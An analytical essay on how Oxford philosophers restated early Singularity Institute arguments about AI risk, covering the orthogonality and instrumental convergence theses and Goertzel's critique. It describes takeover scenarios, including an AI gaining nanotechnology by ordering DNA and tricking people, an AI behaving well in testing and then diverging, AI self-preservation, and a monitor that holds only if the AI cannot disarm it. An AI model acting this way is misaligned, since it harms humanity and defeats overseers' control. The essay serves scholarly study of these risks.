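# How academic restatement hedged and narrowed early claims about AI risk

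## The people, texts and terms involved

Between 2001 and 2010 the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, argued that advanced artificial intelligence would probably end badly for humanity unless its builders first worked out how to make it benevolent. From 2012 philosophers at the University of Oxford restated parts of that argument in academic papers and a book, writing the qualifications into the claims. Two of the restated claims became standard reference points in the debate. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly any goal could in principle go with nearly any level of intelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. People who have read both sets of texts disagree about whether the Oxford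 versions are the old argument with the loose wording removed or a much smaller argument.

### The two institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden et al. (2023) write that the institute set out to build safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the safety problems that anyone's advanced AI would pose. They cannot determine exactly when this change happened. They also note that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete. In any comparison that starts in 2001, the earliest text therefore shows what the institute claimed then but is weak evidence of what its author would defend now.

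The institute worked outside the universities, as did most people who took its subject seriously. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity*, another academic restatement of the period, that the discussion had mostly taken place in internet forums, popular books and the institute's own workshops.

In January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but kept its mission. It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University the month before, and the two organisations wanted to stop people confusing them. MIRI (2013) also said that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Current copies of the 2001 and 2010 texts carry the MIRI name on the first page, which can make them look later than they are. Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public warnings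 ahead of technical research.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with initial funding from James Martin. It was planned to last three years but lasted nineteen. As Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, it closed on 16 April 2024 with a statement that blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" from the university's Faculty of Philosophy.

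At first, artificial intelligence was one of several interests at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the early output leaned towards the ethics of human enhancement. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew beyond what he had planned. The chapter became a research project and then a separate book. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference explicitly about AI, where an early manuscript of that book circulated among participants.

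Sandberg, who worked there, also recalls that in the early years members felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible". The institute then had three salaried researchers besides its director and had to chase grants, and his complaint is largely about which topics they could afford to work on. It falls well short of showing that anyone added the later hedges to claims about AI to satisfy journal referees.

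### The texts

Seven dates mark out the comparison.

- 2001: Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, proposes a design for what the Singularity Institute called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI that reliably benefits humans and does not harm them.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* comes out in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited.
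- 2010: Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, make the institute's case in a few pages. In October the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, an adviser to the institute, attacks its position in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. His "Scary Idea" is the claim that advancing toward general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.
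- 2012: Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will*, names and states the two theses in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*.
- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, the book that grew out of the unruly chapter.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

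The list complicates the account in which outsiders made bold claims and academics then hedged them. The boldest title is the most recent, and an outsider wrote the 2008 chapter for an academic book. The label "Scary Idea", which people still use for the strongest form of the early claim, comes from a critic's own summary of the position.

Researchers at the two institutes read each other's work throughout, rather than forming rival camps. Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Bostrom quotes him in the opening pages of the 2012 paper, and Yudkowsky and colleagues had already cited several of Bostrom's earlier papers. So a difference in wording between an early text and a late one doesn't necessarily mean a difference in belief. Some differences arose because the texts were written for different readers.

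### The terms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as Burden et al. quote him. The definition doesn't specify how such an intellect would be built. Chalmers defines superintelligence as an intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This includes being good at getting what one wants, but not wisdom or kindness.

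A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it leads to something else. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in 2001, using the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal". His example was a person who wants a wet sponge and so puts a dry one in water. Putting the sponge in water is an instrumental goal, and having a wet sponge probably is too, since few people want one except to clean something. The chain of goals eventually has to end at something the person wants for its own sake. The distinction matters for AI because an observer may be able to guess an agent's instrumental goals while knowing almost nothing about its final ones.

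The statistician I. J. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He supposed a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed it, then it could design something better than itself, its successor could do the same, and so on. The argument works only if each round of improvement is not much harder than the last. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge this, weighing the growing ability of AI to do AI research against the chance of diminishing returns once researchers have found the easy improvements.

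Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Burden et al. include this condition when they quote the passage, but Chalmers ends the quotation just before it. Chalmers does acknowledge the danger, listing the end of the human race among the possible outcomes three pages later, but a reader who judged Good by that quotation would think Good was more confident than he was.

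A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that takes AI from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within hours, days or weeks. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote "days or hours" in one place and "weeks or hours" in another, so the boundary was never sharp. An intelligence explosion need not be this fast. Chalmers, for instance, defends one in which each step above human level may take decades. That leaves time to notice a mistake and perhaps correct it, whereas a hard takeoff leaves very little. Much of the urgency in the early texts depends on which of the two the reader has in mind.

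An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A future in which people survive but remain permanently powerless under a machine's control could count, even if nobody dies. A prediction of existential catastrophe therefore covers more outcomes than a prediction of human extinction, so it is more likely to be true.

### Three ways to weaken a claim

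Suppose an engineer tells a town council: "The bridge will fall. Close it." There are three separate things the engineer could take back.

The engineer can lower the stated probability by changing "will fall" to "is likely to fall" or, weaker still, "could in principle fall". The engineer can also narrow the scope, meaning the range of cases that the claim covers, by speaking only of heavy lorries. Finally, the engineer can keep every word about the bridge but drop the recommendation to "close it", leaving the council to work out what follows. Real hedges often make more than one of these changes at once. For example, "The bridge is likely to fall under heavy lorries" both lowers the probability and narrows the scope.

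A writer can restate a claim about AI in the same three ways, by changing "will" to "could", changing "all agents" to "many agents of a certain kind", or leaving out the recommendation.

Weakening a claim is attractive because it can only make the author safer from refutation. If a bridge will fall, then it could fall, but the reverse does not hold. Whenever one claim implies another, the implied claim is at least as probable. Weakened far enough, the claim becomes "the bridge could in principle fall", which is true of every bridge.

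Hedged wording becomes a problem when the council has to decide whether to close the bridge. If closing it for a week would cost the town £100,000 and a collapse would cost £50 million, closing it saves money on average when the chance of a collapse that week is above 1 in 500 (£100,000 divided by £50 million). "Is likely to fall" puts the chance well above that, so it is enough to justify closing the bridge. "Could in principle fall" fits a chance of one in five and a chance of one in a billion equally well, so it doesn't help the council decide. It is useful only for answering a councillor who insists that bridges of this design cannot fall.

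Narrowing a claim's scope is different from other ways of qualifying it, though people tend to group them together. A warning that a bridge is "likely to fall under heavy lorries" covers fewer cases than a warning that it "will fall", but the council may find it more useful because it can respond with a weight limit, which is far cheaper than closing the bridge. The council then needs to know whether heavy lorries use the bridge. Similarly, AI developers can learn a good deal from a claim about "many agents of a certain kind" if they are going to build systems of that kind, and very little otherwise.

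A recommendation also doesn't follow from a probability alone. A town that expects its bridge to fail might reinforce it or build another, and even a low estimate of risk can justify an expensive precaution if the stakes are large enough. It therefore helps to sort the sentences in these texts into possibility claims, probability claims and recommendations before judging how bold each one is.

Some of the early sentences are hard to classify as either forecasts or design rules. Yudkowsky gives the example of a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. He applies the engineer's standard when he tells designers of Friendly AI to assume a hard takeoff. A reader who mistakes that design rule for a forecast will find the text more extreme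 than it is, though the mistake would be understandable here, since a few pages later Yudkowsky says he thinks an ultrarapid takeoff is also the most likely outcome.

There are three main views on whether the restatement made the claims about AI risk easier to defend but less useful for deciding what to do. The first is that the qualifications strengthened the case, because they removed claims the argument never needed and left premises that critics find much harder to reject. The second is that the qualified theses are true or nearly so but don't justify the alarm, because they show that a disaster is possible and the alarm requires that it be probable. The third, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents in its most uncompromising form, is that the careful wording understates the danger and so leads people to do too little about it. These views differ on whether the qualified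 theses can support a high estimate of risk, and whether they guide action any less than the early claims did.

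## What the Singularity Institute claimed between 2001 and 2010

Three documents show what the Singularity Institute argued in its first decade: Yudkowsky's 2001 design for Friendly AI, his 2008 book chapter and the institute's short 2010 summary. A statement as direct as "AI will probably kill everyone" is hard to find in them. Many of the alarming lines are instructions to engineers or predictions that depend on several other things happening first. There are fewer outright forecasts, and the boldest are about how fast AI would improve.

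### Assumptions for engineers

In 2001 Yudkowsky expanded his toll-bridge comparison into a table of what a cautious forecaster and a cautious designer would each assume about advanced AI. Four of its rows are paraphrased below.

| Question | Cautious forecast | Cautious design assumption |
|---|---|---|
| How does an AI improve itself? | Slowly, with human help | Rapidly, with no human input |
| How long does it take to pass far beyond human level? | Months or years | Weeks or hours |
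| How much power does it have? | It works within the world economy and has to cooperate with people | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and needs nobody |
| What if something goes wrong? | Someone can pull the plug on the first version | The first version must contain no error that is beyond repair |

Nanotechnology here means machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, which would let an AI make what it needed without human hands.

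The right-hand column is terrifying as a forecast, but as a specification it is ordinary overbuilding. An AI that stays Friendly under the harshest assumptions should stay Friendly under mild ones, just as a bridge built for tanks can carry a minivan. Yudkowsky distinguished these readings when he discussed hardware. He expected the first AIs to run on conventional multiprocessor machines, but for a safety margin he thought it fair to demand a design that would also work on exotic chips prone to radiation errors. He admitted that a designer who makes enough pessimistic assumptions can make the problem impossible to solve.

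Yudkowsky's other reason for preparing for the extreme case was the size of the stakes. An AI with nanotechnology could affect billions of lives, while an AI that runs a traffic system is responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians. He wrote that, on strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology scenario should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic scenario. The world's population was then roughly six billion, and 0.1% of that is six million. He added that he was not a strict utilitarian and was making only the qualitative point that people should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities when choosing which scenarios to prepare for.

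That argument for precaution would hold even if the extreme scenario were very improbable. Its weakness is that a large enough imagined disaster outweighs any small certain one, and the arithmetic doesn't help determine whether the true probability is 0.1% or a millionth of that.

Yudkowsky was still mixing engineering and forecasting seven years later. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives three reasons for assuming that an AI's intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. The assumption is conservative engineering, it discourages people from proposing to build AI they don't really understand, and such jumps seem probable to him in the real world. Only the third is a reason to expect a jump. A sceptic could accept the engineering reason, reject the forecast and still agree with Yudkowsky about how to design the system. He seems to have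 meant the engineering reason seriously, because he says that if slow improvement were ever the more dangerous case, he would demand a plan that could survive an AI staying near human level for years.

### The forecasts

The 2001 forecast and design rule agree on takeoff speed. Yudkowsky's default scenario was a single self-improving AI that becomes superintelligent and acquires nanotechnology as quickly as physical limits allow. He called this the most likely scenario, but the most likely of several can still have a probability below one half. He was also forecasting how powerful the AI would become, and left open whether it would do harm. A few lines later, he wrote that he hoped such an AI would be a "Transition Guide" that develops dangerous technologies safely and sees humanity through the transition.

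He was also optimistic about the work involved. He thought that Friendly AI might take great depth of understanding, but he expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on it as on the rest of the AI. He therefore thought that a rival that skipped the safety work would gain no huge advantage, at least until computing power became so abundant that people could build AI with little insight. On extinction, he relied on Bostrom, who ranked badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most probable of eleven causes of sudden extinction, though the ranking does not show how probable any of them is.

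The 2008 chapter is more pessimistic. Yudkowsky writes that "sharp jumps in intelligence are possible, likely, and constitute the dominant probability". He says he cannot do a precise calculation from a confirmed theory and presents this as his current opinion, but it is still a strong claim about probability.

His main argument for it is an analogy with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it triggers fewer. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006. Because a generation of neutrons lasted only about a tenth of a second, this was enough to double the reaction every two minutes. The physicists had added uranium and graphite slowly and steadily, but the pile's behaviour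 changed abruptly once the average passed one. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine the same threshold for an AI that rewrites itself. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, progress dies out, but if it leads to 1.0006, progress keeps growing.

The analogy explains how steady research could have a sudden result, but it can't show that one is likely. The likelihood depends on the size of the number for AI, which nobody had measured. Fermi knew the number for his reactor and calculated in advance that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers.

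Yudkowsky also points to human evolution, in which brains grew gradually but humans went from living in caves to building skyscrapers in a short time by evolutionary standards. This is better evidence because it concerns intelligence, but it is a single case, and humans made this progress without redesigning their own brains.

A less famous sentence in the chapter comes closer to predicting disaster. Yudkowsky grants that Friendly AI might be beyond human ability, then says it is "still more likely" that the problem is solvable but nobody will get around to solving it in time. He seems to be ranking two ways to fail, without saying how likely failure is overall. Near the end, he suspects that "our alternatives boil down to becoming smarter or becoming extinct", just after admitting that his reasoning for this has holes. He ends the chapter by saying that if people come to understand intelligence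 exactly, "maybe then we can win".

The chapter's editing history complicates the idea that academic publication made the claims more cautious. In a paragraph of a draft dated 31 August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) told readers that AI was not settled science and that he had given his own conclusions because he could find no major works on the subject to cite. The introduction in the Oxford University Press volume lacks that paragraph, which was a large hedge. The published text does add a smaller hedge, changing the draft's description of AI as the "hardest to discuss" of all the global risks in the book to "probably hardest".

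### Conditions and possibilities

Yudkowsky spends much of the 2008 chapter warning readers against confident stories about AI. In its first sentence he writes that by far the greatest danger is "that people conclude too early that they understand it". He is chiefly concerned with optimists, because he argues that people who wrongly believe their AI will be friendly may switch it on, while those who know they can't make one friendly are not in immediate danger. But the warning applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI will be hostile.

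Yudkowsky describes an error he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, and concludes that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. This assumes that the machine will do what it could do, without showing that it would have a motive to. His first serious example is the crude argument for doom, that a powerful AI could wipe out humanity and therefore we should not build it. He thinks this argument makes the same mistake unless it is supported by a further argument about motive. He says the same of the argument that AI could save millions of lives and therefore we should build it.

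In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky argued that selfishness is an evolved trait. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it produced minds whose goals revolve around themselves. An AI has no such history and would be selfish only if somebody made it so. To illustrate, he imagined pointing at a young AI and saying "Look at that!", and the AI turning round to see what is behind it. For similar reasons, he thought it silly to expect an AI to resent its makers and rebel. He therefore had to explain why a powerful AI would do harm without appealing to hatred or ambition.

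The AI might still look after itself as a means to something else. If it breaks a toe while crossing a room, it has a reason to protect the toe, because it will need to cross other rooms. Yudkowsky also described cooperation as a "convergent subgoal" that would emerge in any mind, whatever its final goals. This wording is close to that of the later instrumental convergence thesis, but much less guarded. He argued that AIs roughly equal to humans would find it useful to get along with them, even if their ultimate aim was to exterminate humanity or build a 200-foot cheesecake. This is one of the least hedged generalisations in the early texts, and a fairly reassuring one, though he expected the cooperation to last only as long as AIs lacked the power to attempt an extermination.

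In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice. His best-known line says that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms that it can use for something else". In context, this claim is conditional on the AI already having nanotechnology, or some equally fast way of acting on the world, and having goals that take no account of people.

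He does sketch how an AI might get that far within about a week. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pays or tricks someone into mixing the results. He warns that every added detail makes a story less probable, and that this is only the route he happened to think of.

Yudkowsky uses a story about the US Army to illustrate how an AI could come to have goals that leave people out. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It classified all 100 test photographs correctly, but the Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal. He worries that a network trained to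 value human smiles might behave well for years and then, once it was powerful enough, fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal he was criticising, replied that the tank analogy does not apply to reinforcement learning in general.

The mechanism is plausible and far more specific than "AI might turn evil". It shows that good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good behaviour later, but it can't establish how often the failure would occur or how often it would be fatal.

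The 2010 summary is even more guarded. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that a "broad range" of AI designs may at first appear safe but "could cause human extinction" if they developed as far as an intelligence explosion. Drawing on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's work on AI "drives", they expect "many" AIs to end up maximising some goal. If such AIs had a better use for the planet's energy than supporting people, human survival "would become unlikely". The institute was already hedging its claims in its own publicity, with words such as "could", "many" and "if", two years before Bostrom's paper.

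In the summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues also say they don't see themselves as having "the job of foretelling that it will go well or poorly", because trying to change a predetermined outcome would be pointless. In the web version they add that they "do not forecast any particular time" for the arrival of advanced AI.

Their reason for not forecasting is poor. An engineer who says a bridge has a one-in-three chance of falling if nobody repairs it is not calling the collapse inevitable, and the council needs that number to decide whether to repair the bridge. The institute could have given a similar conditional estimate, but it left readers to supply their own.

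The two versions of the summary also differ in tone. The web version says that most AIs' goals should be "trivially stable" when the AIs examine them, and that programmers may be able to give "very strong guarantees" about an AI's motives. The PDF drops "trivially" and "very". Its reference list includes a page accessed in May 2012, so the milder wording may well be later than the 2010 date on the first page. These edits tempered the institute's confidence in its solution but left its warning about extinction unchanged.

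### Goertzel's reconstruction

Ben Goertzel knew the institute and its arguments well. In an endorsement printed in the front matter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In 2008 the institute helped to pay for OpenCog, his open-source project to build general AI, and for a while he held the title of director of research. He was still building OpenCog when he wrote his essay, and the institute's arguments implied that he should stop.

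Goertzel's essay, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carries on its website, contains the wording that lasted. It says that progress toward advanced general AI without a design for "provably non-dangerous" AI is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel offers this as a fair approximation, since different people had put the idea in different ways. Later in the essay he writes that such an AI is "almost sure to kill us all" and that researchers who succeed are "bound to kill everybody". Each phrase implies a higher probability than the one before, and only "highly likely" is part of his considered definition.

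His main complaint is that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. He asked readers to send him one if it existed. In its absence he pieced together four premises from discussions and online material:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
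2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into caring little or nothing for them.
3. Once general AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to produce an AI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

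Goertzel thinks the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises, but he mostly does not accept them. He finds the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he wonders whether enough intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He considers human values robust because they have changed continually and already take many forms. He thinks a hard takeoff is possible but very unlikely before some AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expects gradual progress to that point. He says he has no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes if a hard takeoff happened, and that experiments with early systems would be the way to find out.

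He anticipates the reply that the idea might be true even if nobody has proved it. He answers that pointing out a scary possibility is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely". When he reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, he had a much longer argument to assess.

Even someone who accepts all four premises may not reach "highly likely". In Goertzel's summary of the argument, an AI without a provably Friendly design will *probably* have a hard takeoff, and this will *probably* lead to a superhuman AI that doesn't keep humans around. If "probably" means 70% at each step, the chance of both is 49%. An overall chance of 90% would require about 95% at each step. Defenders could add the chance of disaster without a hard takeoff, which the reconstruction omits, but they would need a separate argument for it.

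### How well the label fits

Most of the ideas Goertzel drew on appear in the institute's publications. The 2008 chapter describes a vast space of possible minds and sharp jumps in intelligence, and the 2010 summary says that human values are extremely complicated and that most random changes to them would be for the worse. But neither document contains a passage that joins these ideas, attaches a likelihood to each and concludes "highly likely", so his complaint on that point was justified.

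Goertzel's first premise fits the 2008 chapter badly, however. Nobody builds an AI by picking a mind at random, and Yudkowsky tells readers to resist the temptation to generalise over all possible minds. His argument in the chapter rests more on how programmers go wrong. They train a system on examples, it learns something other than what they meant, and they find out too late. None of Goertzel's premises covers this kind of error, which the tank story illustrates, so refuting the "random mind" argument would not answer it.

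The phrase "provably non-dangerous" also overstates what the institute asked for. Yudkowsky and colleagues said outright that nobody can guarantee the outcome of an AI's actions in the world. They hoped for guarantees about what the AI is trying to do. Similarly, someone inspecting a chess program could confirm that it searches for winning moves but couldn't promise that it would win. Goertzel objected that a proof might fail when physicists next revise the laws of physics. This objection applies more to a guarantee of safe outcomes than to a guarantee of motives, though his other objection, that nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise goal, applies to both.

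Goertzel's "Scary Idea" is a reasonable inference from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, though it is a poor paraphrase of any sentence in it. Yudkowsky says that sharp jumps in intelligence are the dominant probability, that under such conditions someone must get Friendly AI right on the first try, and that the AI research community does not see the problem. A reader who puts those three statements together will expect things to go badly. The 2010 disclaimer doesn't contradict this inference, because someone can decline to predict how things will turn out and still believe they will turn out badly if nobody solves the problem first.

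Supporters made stronger claims than any in the three documents. Goertzel wrote his essay after readers left a large number of comments on an earlier post about his project. By his account, many of them said that creating general AI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. One told him that anyone who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, but he insisted that the view was common in the comments and in private emails. He was the target of these messages and paraphrases most of them, so his account is weak evidence of how typical they were. It does explain why he answered a claim of near-certainty that the institute itself had not published.

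Goertzel also wrote that most of the well-informed futurists who knew the institute's view well rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Bostrom as one of them. In an online discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether this was correct and whether there was a reference. Someone pointed to Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which cautions against building AI that is not friendly. A reader objected that Goertzel urged caution too. The readers wanted to know whether Bostrom thought that projects like Goertzel's would probably end the human race unless somebody worked out a theory of Friendly AI first. The cited passage warns against assuming that artificial minds would resemble human ones, and Bostrom could have written it whether he put the chance of extinction at 5% or at 95%.

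## How the orthogonality thesis was qualified

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues about which artificial minds are possible but doesn't say how likely he thinks anyone is to build each kind. The paper's orthogonality thesis has since been reworded several times, mostly by people who share his worries about AI.

### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent with that combination. The thesis is that an agent is possible at nearly every point, and Bostrom hedges it with "in principle" and, twice, "more or less". One possible agent is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another has the goal of calculating digits of pi for ever. The graph doesn't show where the agents that people build will cluster.

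The words "in principle" limit the thesis to what is logically possible. This makes it very hard to refute, because a critic has to show that some combination of goal and intelligence cannot exist, not just that nobody would ever build it. It also means that the thesis cannot be used to forecast anything.

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with the system's decision-making, which may take processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. These exceptions barely weaken Bostrom's thesis, since none of them rules out a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

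Bostrom qualified the thesis more carefully in some places than in others. In a passage quoted in *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), he reduces the exceptions to a bracketed "with some caveats" and then writes that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal". The definition in his 2014 book, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), includes "in principle" and uses "more or less" twice.

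### Intelligence without good judgement

Bostrom's definition of intelligence protects the thesis more than any of these hedges. Because he counts skill at planning but not wisdom, a system can be highly intelligent without asking whether its goals are worthwhile. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could instead count as a form of intelligence. By that definition, a paperclip maximiser is less intelligent than it looks, and the thesis may well be false. The machine would be just as dangerous, though, because calling its goals unreasonable would not change what it could do. In Arbital's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines such a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures for capturing a star's energy.

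David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact about ethics without wanting to act on any of them. Hume's view supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

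Bostrom also makes the thesis compatible with a strong form of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, there might be moral facts that motivate every fully rational agent, and a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it needs to grasp them. The thesis also leaves open whether people who set out to build intelligent machines will tend to produce fully rational ones.

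Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument for existential risk depends on a broader kind of intelligence than the orthogonality thesis does. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would outdo humans in virtually every field, including ethics. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so such a machine should be able to do the same. A machine with only narrow planning skill might keep a silly goal forever, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it could take over, since programs such as AlphaGo already play board games better than any human without threatening anyone.

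Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the ability to revise a goal is not a reason to revise it. If a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips each would produce. By that standard, its present goal is nearly always better. He describes an exception in which a more powerful machine offers it a permanent heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it converts to conservation and threatens to smash it if it refuses.

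Häggström admits that his reply is a little circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind. The reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Even if it does hold, humans might not be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure.

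A 2020 survey of philosophers gives a rough idea of how demanding it is to require both moral realism and internalism, roughly the view that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that 65% of specialists in metaethics accept or lean towards realism, and 41% accept or lean towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, in which case the true share is smaller.

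Dung also argues that internalism wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence. Internalists usually accept that an ethics professor could write excellent papers on morality and feel no pull to behave morally. They deny only that this professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips would not have made a genuine moral judgement.

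That answers an argument from the meaning of moral words, but not a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton, which Dung also discusses. Railton suspects that learners develop moral sensitivity together with their other abilities, so moral sensitivity would be hard to remove without damaging the rest. If he is right, highly capable machines would usually turn out decent. Bostrom's thesis could still be true, because an indecent one would remain possible.

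### Possible and easy

In his fourth footnote, Bostrom writes that the thesis implies that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but not that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. This hedge makes the outlook worse, because it counters the optimistic inference that developers can simply pick a nice goal since any goal can go with any intelligence.

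A few pages earlier, after describing the machines that count sand, calculate pi and make paperclips, he makes the bolder claim that it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals like these" than one with human-like values. He states this without a "probably" and gives no argument for it there. The claim is about how easy such AIs are to build, a question his footnote excludes from the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the claim asserts a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals.

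Even so, the AI that is easier to build is not always the more likely one, because what gets built also depends on what builders want. Bostrom allows for this when he lists ways to predict how a superintelligence will behave. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it, and if they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Neither method would work if a superintelligence's goals were random.

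### Armstrong's retreat

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended the thesis but conceded that it, "taken literally, is false." Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and it is hard to see how it became efficient at all. Other goals are unworkable. No agent can function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if the agent needs twenty years to check what the goal is.

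He therefore defends a restricted form of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence. He argues for this directly for agents that are possible in theory. For agents that people could build, he says his results don't amount to proof, and he falls back on a still weaker form, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible final goals.

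The theoretical case starts from AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. The recipe is the same for every signal, but no computer could carry it out. Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would serve its goal. That machine would pursue the goal as well as is physically possible. A sceptic who thinks even this machine might not be very intelligent must also believe, Armstrong argues, that a human society with huge resources, every incentive and a million years to work would fail to build an efficient machine with that goal. The society would even be unable to pursue the goal itself, an inability that he thinks contradicts everything known about human nature.

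For human-level AI he relies on the variety of human beings, who include saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. If anyone has ever had a goal, he argues, people who can build human-level AI could build one with the same goal. To extend the range of possible goals, he argues that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, so a programmer could build both the worker and the gunman into one system. A simple monitor would check progress towards some goal and punish the rest of the system when progress stopped. This works only if the worker can't disarm the monitor, which is more plausible for a human-level AI than for a superhuman one.

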